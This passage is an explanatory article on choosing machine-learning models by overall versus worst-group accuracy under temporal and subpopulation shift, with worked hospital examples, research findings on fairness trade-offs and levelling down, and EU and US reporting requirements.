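The two metrics can also diverge when a model gains accuracy on a large group through a shortcut that fails on a small one. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) found that majority and minority accuracy followed a curve, which they call a "moon shape", instead of a straight line. According to their project page, *On the Nonlinear Correlation of ML Performance between Data Subpopulations* (2023), they trained 500 models with different designs, settings and training times on each of six datasets. One group made up most of the training data, for example 90 per cent, while the shifted test set contained equal numbers from both groups.

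Three of the datasets contained a spurious correlation, a feature that goes with the correct answer in the training data but is not a reliable sign of it. The curve was strongest on these. Up to a turning point, models with higher overall accuracy could be worse on the minority. Three invented models show the pattern:

| Model | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Overall, minority 10% | Overall, minority 50% |
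|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 78% | 70% |
| B | 90% | 50% | 86% | 70% |
| C | 95% | 75% | 93% | 85% |

Between models A and B, overall accuracy on the training mix favours B and worst-group accuracy favours A. Model C is best on both metrics, so whether they conflict depends on which models the developers can choose from.

In an experiment, Liang and colleagues kept the groups at 60 and 40 per cent of the training data and varied only the strength of the spurious correlation. The relation curved more as the spurious correlation grew stronger. They also proved that the accuracy gap between the groups depends on this strength and on the difference between the model's true positive and true negative rates.

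A simple case shows how. Let $q_g$ be the share of positive examples in group $g$, and suppose the model has the same true positive rate $s$ and true negative rate $u$ in both groups. Each group's accuracy is $q_g s + (1-q_g)u$, so the gap is

$$a_1 - a_2 = (q_1 - q_2)(s - u).$$

If 70 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other are positive, and the model is right about 90 per cent of positives and 60 per cent of negatives in both groups, the accuracy gap between the groups is 0.4 × 30 = 12 points. The gap would be larger if the model also used group membership as a clue.

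These experiments changed the mix of groups, not the date. They are relevant to temporal shift because a group that is small in the training data may be much larger by the final step, and because a shortcut learned from old data may stop working for some groups before others. The experiments don't show how often either happens.

### Which problems the training methods can fix

Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models to find out when special training methods raise worst-group accuracy. They compared 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. For each method, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, chose the one that did best on validation data and repeated it three times. In the hardest version of the test, neither the training data nor the validation data had group labels.

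The methods gave consistent improvements only for spurious correlations and for class imbalance, in which one answer is much rarer than another in the training data. They helped little with attribute imbalance, in which one kind of person or input is rare, and on average did not help with attributes missing from the training data.

Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in a simpler experiment. They kept the features a network had learned through standard training and retrained only its last stage, the classifier, on balanced data.

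| Problem in the training data | Change in worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Class imbalance | +11.9 points |
| Spurious correlation | +8.1 points |
| Attribute imbalance | 0.0 points |
| Missing attribute | −0.4 points |

Balancing works when the data contain useful examples that standard training neglects, but it can't add examples of something new. The later African satellite images, which show kinds of housing absent from the earlier ones, are closest to the last row. This may be one reason why the two metrics conflict so clearly on CivilComments but not on the satellite task. If no available method can raise the worst group's accuracy, judging by that accuracy will rarely change which model ranks first.

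### Choosing when to stop training

The metric also matters before developers compare finished models, because a network's accuracy changes as it trains and developers usually keep the version that scores best on validation data. Yang and colleagues tested several rules for choosing this version without group records. The table shows how much worst-group test accuracy each rule lost, on average across six datasets, compared with always picking the best version for the worst group.

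| Highest validation score used | Worst-group accuracy lost |
|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 1.8 points |
| Balanced accuracy | 2.7 points |
| Worst-class F1 | 5.1 points |
| AUC | 8.4 points |
| Overall accuracy | 15.0 points |

Worst-class accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy across groups of cases that share the same correct answer. For the hospital, it would be the accuracy for patients who returned or for patients who did not, whichever is lower. Developers need only the labels to form these groups, so they can use the metric even when they don't know anyone's age, sex or ethnicity.

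Selecting a model by overall accuracy reduced subgroup accuracy by an average of 30.9 points on one set of chest X-rays, but by only 1.9 on a set of cat and dog photographs. The loss is likely to be large when one answer is rare and the groups are partly defined by the answer, because the model with the best overall accuracy may neglect the rare answer. Checking accuracy for each answer is less likely to catch a failure that affects one region across many answers. For example, a drop in accuracy in Africa spread over 62 kinds of building and land use might barely change the lowest score for any one kind.

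Choosing a model by a small group's own validation score isn't always better, because that score may be mostly noise, as in some of Mussard and colleagues' tests.

### Worst-group accuracy and false alarms

A model with higher worst-group accuracy may also raise more false alarms. Yang and colleagues found that, across their models, group-balanced accuracy rose with worst-group accuracy, but worst-case precision fell in the datasets they plotted. For each answer a model can give, precision is the share of those predictions that are correct, and worst-case precision is the lowest of these shares.

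In this invented example, the hospital compares two versions of its classifier on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom returned. Patients are grouped by both age and the correct answer.

| Group | Patients | Correct, cautious version | Correct, sensitive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 or under, returned | 60 | 42 (70%) | 51 (85%) |
| Over 75, returned | 40 | 20 (50%) | 32 (80%) |
| 75 or under, did not return | 800 | 784 (98%) | 680 (85%) |
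| Over 75, did not return | 100 | 95 (95%) | 80 (80%) |
| All patients | 1,000 | 941 (94.1%) | 843 (84.3%) |

The sensitive version raises worst-group accuracy from 50 to 80 per cent. Adding up the groups gives the confusion table, which counts each kind of correct and incorrect prediction:

| | Cautious version | Sensitive version |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to return, and did | 62 | 83 |
| Predicted to return, but did not | 21 | 140 |
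| Predicted not to return, but did | 38 | 17 |
| Predicted not to return, and did not | 879 | 760 |
| Precision of "returns" | 62/83 = 75% | 83/223 = 37% |

The sensitive version finds 21 more patients who will return, but it also raises 119 more false alarms. These barely affect worst-group accuracy, because they are spread over 900 patients and accuracy is still at least 80 per cent in both groups of those patients. The extra false alarms may be acceptable if each prediction of a return leads to a phone call from a nurse, but may not be if it leads to an invasive test.

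Precision depends on how common the outcome is. With $\pi$ for the share of patients who return,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi)(1-u)}.$$

If returns became half as common by the final step and accuracy in every group stayed the same, the sensitive version's precision would fall from 37 to about 22 per cent, while worst-group accuracy would not change.

Yang and colleagues call the trade-off fundamental. It is hard to avoid when developers only change how often the same model gives a positive answer, but a model with better information about the patients could improve both measures.

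### Validation data from an earlier period

Under temporal shift, developers have to choose a model before they know how it will perform at the final step. They therefore use validation data from an earlier period, when the models may have ranked differently.

For the satellite networks, standard training had the highest overall accuracy, followed by group DRO, IRM and CORAL, on validation images from the training years, images from 2013 to 2015 and the final test images. The order by worst-region accuracy changed from one set of images to the next.

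| Training | Worst region, training years | Worst region, 2013–2015 | Worst region, final step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 59.2% | 48.9% | 32.3% |
| Group DRO | 57.9% | 46.5% | 30.8% |
| IRM | 56.6% | 47.5% | 30.0% |
| CORAL | 55.9% | 47.1% | 31.7% |

Standard training had the highest accuracy in every column, so a developer using either metric would have picked it in any period. Without it, a developer choosing by worst-region accuracy would have picked group DRO from the first column and IRM from the second, but CORAL was best at the final step. The differences are small, so noise could explain most of these changes.

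The worst region also changed for all four methods, from Europe on the early test images to Africa at the final step, so choosing by early worst-region accuracy meant choosing the best model for Europe. Choosing by early accuracy in Africa would not have helped much. IRM had the highest accuracy there in the training years, at 69.7 per cent, and the lowest at the final step, although the early scores were too close to separate the methods.

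Choosing a model by overall accuracy can also go wrong if the mix of groups changes. In the invented example above, model B's overall accuracy is 8 points higher than model A's when the minority makes up 10 per cent of the data. The models tie when the minority share reaches 50 per cent, and A leads beyond that, although neither model's accuracy changes for either group. Outcome shift can also reverse the ranking by making one model's shortcut useless while another model keeps working.

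More recent validation data should reduce these problems. Koh and colleagues chose network settings using images either from the training years or from 2013 to 2015. Worst-region accuracy at the final step was 31.9 per cent with the training-year images and 32.8 per cent with the later ones. In the tumour task, using validation data from a different hospital raised accuracy at the test hospital from 65.8 to 70.3 per cent, though results there varied greatly between runs. However, they note that in earlier work on another collection of datasets, validation data from the training sources led to better choices.

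Developers cannot train on the recent labels they set aside for validation. They can regain some of the benefit of those labels by choosing the settings first and then retraining with the validation period included, but they would have no later validation data on which to check the new model. They should not use the final-step data to choose the settings, because the model that happens to do best on those examples will tend to have a score that is too high.

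## Arguments for judging a model by each metric

When overall accuracy and worst-group accuracy rank candidate models differently, developers need a reason to follow one of them. The usual argument for overall accuracy is that it predicts how many mistakes a model will make. The arguments for worst-group accuracy are that it limits how far overall accuracy can fall if the mix of groups changes, and that using it gives priority to the people the model serves worst.

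### Overall accuracy as a count of expected errors

Suppose the hospital expects to discharge $N$ patients next year, with a share $q_g$ of them in age group $g$. If its classifier keeps the same accuracy $a_g$ in each group, the expected number of wrong predictions is

$$N\sum_g q_g\,(1-a_g).$$

When the age groups' shares of patients match those in the test, the expected number of errors among $N$ patients is $N(1-A)$, where $A$ is overall accuracy. With 1,000 patients and an overall accuracy of 85.5 per cent, the hospital should expect 145 errors. If every error is equally harmful, the model with the highest overall accuracy causes the least expected harm. The hospital can work this out without knowing anyone's age, which helps when group records are missing.

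The argument assumes that the test data match the patients the classifier will meet and that all errors are equally serious. Under temporal shift, the first assumption may not hold, because even the latest test data come from the past. One reply is that the hospital can correct for a new mix of patients before it has any new labels. If it expects the over-75s to grow from 10 to 20 per cent of patients and the under-50s to shrink from 60 to 50 per cent, the formula gives an overall accuracy of 82.5 per cent, or 175 errors per 1,000 patients.

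That reply supports the reasoning about expected errors, but the correction requires the subgroup accuracies, so a single number isn't enough. The correction also fails if accuracy changes within a group. If the classifier's accuracy for the over-75s also fell from 60 to 50 per cent, the hospital would have 195 errors. A defender of overall accuracy can still say that choosing between models doesn't require an exact forecast, because a model with a large lead may stay ahead under changes that would reverse a small lead.

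The premise that all errors are equally harmful is harder to defend. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) give the example of cancer screening, where a missed cancer does far more harm than an unnecessary scan.

Developers can respond by weighting each kind of error by its harm and choosing the model with the lowest expected total. In the earlier invented hospital example, the sensitive version of the classifier missed 21 fewer returns than the cautious one but raised 119 more false alarms. The sensitive version is therefore the better choice if a missed return does more than about 5.7 times as much harm as a false alarm (119 / 21). This method still adds up expected harm, but the total is no longer overall accuracy.

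The harm done by an error can also change over time. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that a health authority that can screen only a fixed share of the population may prefer the model that finds the most cases within that limit. The sensitive version flags 223 patients in every 1,000. If the hospital's nurses can call all of them, a false alarm leads to one unnecessary phone call. If staff cuts leave time for only 150 calls, some false alarms will take the place of calls to patients who will return, which makes false alarms more harmful.

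### Worst-group accuracy as a limit on the harm from a new mix

Developers who don't know the future mix of groups can ask how bad overall accuracy could get. Suppose every subgroup accuracy $a_g$ stays fixed while the shares change to any $q_g$ that add up to one. No group's accuracy is below the worst-group accuracy $W$, so

$$\sum_g q_g\,a_g \;\ge\; \sum_g q_g\,W = W .$$

If everyone belongs to the worst group, overall accuracy equals worst-group accuracy, $W$. Therefore, $W$ is the lowest overall accuracy that any future mix of groups could produce.

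The lowest subgroup accuracy is a minimum for overall accuracy only if each person belongs to exactly one group on the list. Suppose two overlapping groups contain three people between them. One person belongs to both groups and gets a correct prediction, while the other two belong to one group each and get wrong ones. Accuracy is 50 per cent in each group but only 33 per cent overall. Developers can avoid this by splitting overlapping groups into separate ones, though each then has fewer examples. Splitting doesn't help with a kind of person who appears only after the test.

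A more practical objection is that the worst mix is often unrealistic. The hospital will not start treating only patients over 75. If it is confident that they will never exceed 20 per cent of its patients, the worst case is 20 per cent over 75 and the rest aged 50 to 75, the next-worst group. Overall accuracy would then be 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 85 = 80 per cent, well above the limit of 60. Judging models by $W$ makes most sense when developers have no idea what the mix will be.

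The limit also holds only if subgroup accuracies stay fixed, and temporal shift often changes them. The original satellite network in *WILDS* had a worst-region accuracy of 58.3 per cent on images from its training years. If its accuracy in each region had stayed fixed, its overall accuracy could not have fallen below that for any mix of regions, but it was 53.0 per cent on the later images.

Developers could allow for such changes by assuming that accuracy in group $g$ will fall by at most $\delta_g$ points. The lowest possible overall accuracy is then

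$$\min_g\,(a_g-\delta_g).$$

Choosing $\delta_g$ is difficult. In Africa it would have had to be almost 37 points, and the network's good results there in the training years did not indicate that such a large value was needed.

### Experiments with shifted minority groups

A recent training method tries to prepare a model for changes inside groups as well as changes in their shares. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, start from the idea of an ambiguity set, which is the collection of possible future data distributions that a training method guards against. For group DRO, the set contains every mixture of the training groups. Theirs also lets each group's own distribution move:

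$$\mathcal{Q}=\Big\{\sum_g \beta_g Q_g \;:\; d(Q_g,P_g)\le \epsilon_g \text{ for every } g\Big\}.$$

The shares $\beta_g$ can take any values that add up to one. $P_g$ is the distribution of group $g$ in training, $Q_g$ is a possible future one, and $d$ is the distance between them. The set is called hierarchical because it has two levels, the shares and the groups.

Roughly, a distribution is within $\epsilon_g$ of the training data if moving each example by at most $\epsilon_g$, without changing its label, could produce it. Distances are measured between the network's internal representations of the images, so the distributions within this limit can include kinds of image that were absent from the training data, which reweighting the existing examples could not add. The limit is $\epsilon_g = \epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group. It is larger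 for smaller groups because a small sample is a less reliable guide to the group. Examples in a group of 100 can move ten times as far as those in a group of 10,000.

During training, the method shifts each example's representation, within its limit, in the direction that raises the loss. It then gives more weight to groups whose shifted examples have high losses, and updates the network.

Jo and colleagues tested this by making the smallest group differ between training and testing in three image datasets. The table compares worst-group accuracy with and without this change.

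| Images | Change in the small group | Group DRO, without change | Group DRO, with change | New method, without change | New method, with change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Upright in training, rotated by 90° in the test | 73.1% | 65.9% | 73.6% | 71.8% |
| Birds | Waterfowl in training, seabirds in the test | 94.1% | 91.7% | 95.1% | 93.7% |
| Celebrities | No glasses in training, glasses in the test | 89.3% | 59.8% | 90.4% | 72.1% |

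(The bird scores without the change come from a corrected version of the dataset. The original labels three species of land bird as waterbirds, and with those labels group DRO appeared to do slightly better after the change.)

In the celebrity photographs, the task was to recognise blond hair and the small group was blond men. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell by almost 30 points when the only blond men in the test wore glasses. Its average accuracy, which weights each group by its share of the training data, fell only from 92.6 to 92.4 per cent because blond men made up about 1 per cent of that data. Worst-group accuracy also fell by 29 to 35 points for three other methods that use group labels.

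Worst-group accuracy therefore revealed the failure well once it had happened, and much better than average accuracy did. But the earlier score of 89.3 per cent did not indicate how the model would perform on a changed group. This distinction matters at the final step, where developers use the same score to describe the latest period and to decide whether to trust the model in the next one.

The new method reduced the damage but still lost 18 points on the celebrity data. The tests also favour it somewhat, because the researchers designed the changes to expose the weakness their method addresses. None of the changes came from the passage of time, and the comparison on changed groups leaves out standard training. The results show that a small change within a group can undo a model's protection against changes in group shares, but they don't measure how often this happens in use.

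### Fairness to the worst-off group

The moral argument for worst-group accuracy doesn't depend on the future mix of groups. The argument is that accurate predictions benefit the people concerned, and a benefit matters more when it goes to those who are worst off. If low accuracy identifies the worst-off group, developers should prefer the model that does best for that group. Yang and colleagues note that when the groups are demographic, this is the same goal as minimax fairness, which seeks the best possible performance for whichever group fares worst.

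Each premise is open to challenge. Some predictions don't benefit the people they concern, such as those used to select taxpayers for an audit. The group with the lowest accuracy may be better off in every other respect, or its outcomes may be harder for any model to predict. Accuracy also counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary scan as equal errors, so the group with the lowest accuracy may not be the one that suffers most. Developers can meet this last objection by using the lowest group score on a more relevant measure, such as the share of cancers found.

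People often confuse this argument with a demand for equal scores. That demand faces a separate problem, which philosophers call the levelling-down objection, that equality can come from making the better-off worse off without helping anybody. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that this is common in machine learning, and a version of their screening example with invented numbers shows how it happens.

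Suppose a system that predicts lung cancer catches 85 of every 100 future cases among white patients but only 70 of every 100 among Black patients. Its developers can relabel as high risk some of the Black patients whose predictions are least certain. This might raise the number caught to 78, but it would also cause more false alarms, and the developers may reasonably decide that relabelling more Black patients would cause too many. They could close the remaining gap of seven cases by relabelling some white patients as low risk until the system catches only 78 of their cases too. Seven more of every 100 future cases among white patients would then go undetected, and no Black patient would be better off.

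The cause is usually how developers select models rather than a wish to do harm. A rule that two groups must have equal scores does not specify what the score should be, so developers choose the most accurate model that satisfies it. Changing predictions that were already uncertain closes a gap with the least loss of accuracy. Both groups have such predictions, so the solution that loses the least accuracy raises one group's score and lowers the other's.

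Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on census and credit records. With both toolkits, equalising the groups raised the disadvantaged group's scores and lowered the advantaged group's. They also cite a study of image classifiers in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap while finding a smaller share of true cases in every group.

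They object only to losses that are not needed for another group's gain. If a hospital has 50 follow-up places, giving more to one group leaves fewer for the other, which is a different moral question. They conclude that a loss that helps nobody is rarely justifiable in current uses of machine learning.

Judging a model by its worst group avoids part of this objection. In the screening example, the lowest share of cancers found in any group is 78 per cent both before and after the system gets worse for white patients, so a developer using this metric would have no reason to make the change, but no reason against it either. Breaking ties by the next-lowest group supplies a reason against it, because that group's share falls from 85 per cent to 78.

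### A choice between two versions of the classifier

Prioritizing the worst group can also make a model much less accurate for everyone else. Suppose the hospital is choosing between its original classifier and a rebuilt version trained to do better on older patients. The table shows how many people in each group each version misclassifies.

| Age group | Patients | Wrong, original | Wrong, rebuilt | Difference |
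|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 600 | 60 (10%) | 78 (13%) | +18 |
| 50 to 75 | 300 | 45 (15%) | 54 (18%) | +9 |
| Over 75 | 100 | 40 (40%) | 25 (25%) | −15 |
| All patients | 1,000 | 145 (14.5%) | 157 (15.7%) | +12 |

The original model has higher overall accuracy (85.5 per cent, against 84.3 for the rebuilt version), but the rebuilt version has higher worst-group accuracy (75 per cent against 60). The rebuilt version makes 15 fewer errors among patients over 75 and 27 more among the other patients.

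Suppose an error does $r$ times as much harm to a patient over 75 as to anyone else. The total harm is then $105+40r$ for the original and $132+25r$ for the rebuilt version. These are equal when $15r=27$, or $r=1.8$. If a wrong prediction is more than 1.8 times as harmful for patients over 75, perhaps because more of them live alone, the rebuilt version does less harm in total.

That threshold depends on the proportion of older patients. When they made up only 5 per cent of discharges, as in 2020, the same subgroup accuracies would have given a threshold of 3.8. If they make up more than a sixth of all patients, the threshold drops below 1, and the rebuilt version has the higher overall accuracy too.

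If the rebuilt version had instead raised accuracy for the over-75s by only one point and lowered it for everyone else by ten, it would have made one fewer error among the older patients and 90 more among the others. It would still have had the higher worst-group accuracy, by 61 per cent to 60. But choosing it would be justified only if an error for an older patient were more than 90 times as bad as an error for anyone else, and few people would accept that.

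The hospital may not have to choose between the two versions, because it knows every patient's age and could use the original for patients up to 75 and the rebuilt version for the rest. That would leave 60 + 45 + 25 = 130 errors, fewer than either version alone, and worst-group accuracy would be 75 per cent. Giving everyone the rebuilt version would then be a kind of levelling down, because the younger patients' extra errors would no longer help anybody. Developers can't combine models like this if they don't know who belongs to the group, or if the group depends on the correct answer. The law may also restrict the use of attributes such as ethnicity in making predictions.

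### Floors, averages and full reports

One compromise is to set a minimum accuracy for every group and choose the model with the highest overall accuracy among those that meet it. The hospital would keep the original classifier if the minimum were 55 per cent and switch to the rebuilt version if it were 70 per cent. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a version of this called minimum rate constraints, in which developers set thresholds for acceptable harm and improve performance for groups that fall short, instead of trying to make all groups equal.

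A floor defines which failures are unacceptable and stops a tiny gain for one group from outweighing large losses for others. But someone still has to choose how high to set it, and improvements in a group that stays below it don't count. If the hospital required 80 per cent, neither version would pass, and the hospital would need another rule to decide whether to use the better one or neither. A single floor may also be unreachable for a group whose outcomes are hard to predict, and a small group can pass or fail by chance.

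Under temporal shift, a group can also meet the floor at the final step and miss it soon after. In the hospital's invented three-year record, accuracy for patients over 75 fell from 78 to 70 and then to 60 per cent. This group would meet a floor of 55 per cent in 2023, but another 10-point fall would put it below the floor. The hospital could require a margin above the floor for any group whose accuracy has been falling.

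Group-balanced accuracy gives every group the same weight, so it does not require choosing a floor. It is 78.3 per cent for the original classifier and 81.3 per cent for the rebuilt version. But it counts one error on a patient over 75 as much as six errors on patients under 50, only because the younger group is six times as large.

The weights also depend on how the groups are defined. If the hospital split its patients aged 75 or under into six groups, each with the same 3-point loss, and kept the over-75s as one group, group-balanced accuracy would favour the original classifier.

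A weighted sum of overall and worst-group accuracy makes the trade-off explicit:

$$S=\lambda A+(1-\lambda)W .$$

With equal weights ($\lambda=0.5$), the original scores 72.75 and the rebuilt version 79.65. The original scores higher only if overall accuracy gets more than about 93 per cent of the weight. Equal weights make one error for a patient over 75 count as much as eleven for anyone else, because that patient affects both parts of the sum and belongs to a small group. The weights determine how much a gain in one score offsets a loss in the other, but the formula provides no basis for choosing them. It would be more direct for the hospital to estimate the relative harm of the errors, as in the calculation of $r$.

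Developers can also report every score and leave the ranking to others. Hospitals with many or few older patients can then weight the same results by their own patient mix and by how serious they consider each error. A full table also reveals levelling down, in which the gap between groups narrows because the better-served group does worse. Mittelstadt and colleagues criticise the common practice of reducing two groups' scores to the difference between them, since a smaller difference doesn't show whether one group has gained or the other has lost. They consider such differences useful as a warning that groups fare differently, but risky as a target for choosing models.

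With a full report, readers can rule out any model that is no better than a rival in any group and worse in at least one. They can't use it alone to choose between the original and rebuilt classifiers, because each is better for some group. That choice requires a decision rule, and stating the rule before the final-step test prevents a developer from picking one afterwards that favours the preferred model.

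### What EU and US regulators ask for

Regulators in the European Union and the United States have mostly asked for several scores. The EU's AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, lending and medical devices. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires providers to state the accuracy they expect overall and for the specific people or groups the system is intended to be used on. Providers must also explain why their performance metrics suit the system, describe any trade-offs they made to comply with the act, and include a plan for monitoring the system after its release.

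The annex sets no minimum accuracy for any group and doesn't rank one metric above another. A provider could document the hospital's original classifier or the rebuilt one, as long as it reported the scores and explained its choices. The provider also largely decides which groups to list.

These documentation duties did not yet apply in December 2026 because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by EU product-safety law, such as medical devices. The amendment keeps Annex IV as the minimum but lets smaller companies supply the information on a simplified form. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital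 Omnibus on AI* (2026).

Under the European Union amendment, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply generally falls under them only if its design later changes significantly. Developers who leave a model unchanged may therefore not have to report its subgroup accuracy, even though such models are the most exposed to ageing. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The amendment also lets more organisations process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias, where this is strictly necessary and under strict safeguards. This could help organisations that lack the records needed to measure subgroup accuracy.

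In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on medical devices that use AI. It recommends that a device's labelling give performance measures, such as the share of true cases found, with a confidence interval for each estimate. The labelling should also describe performance across important subgroups, which can be defined by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, hospital site or the equipment that collected the data. If users can adjust how readily the device gives a positive result, the FDA recommends a subgroup analysis for each setting.

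The draft is in some ways more specific than the European annex, since it names likely subgroups and recommends reporting the uncertainty of the scores. But its recommendations are not binding and don't set a minimum for subgroup performance. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that the agency had made finalising the guidance a top priority for the 2027 fiscal year, which ends in September 2027. The guidance was still a draft in early December 2026.
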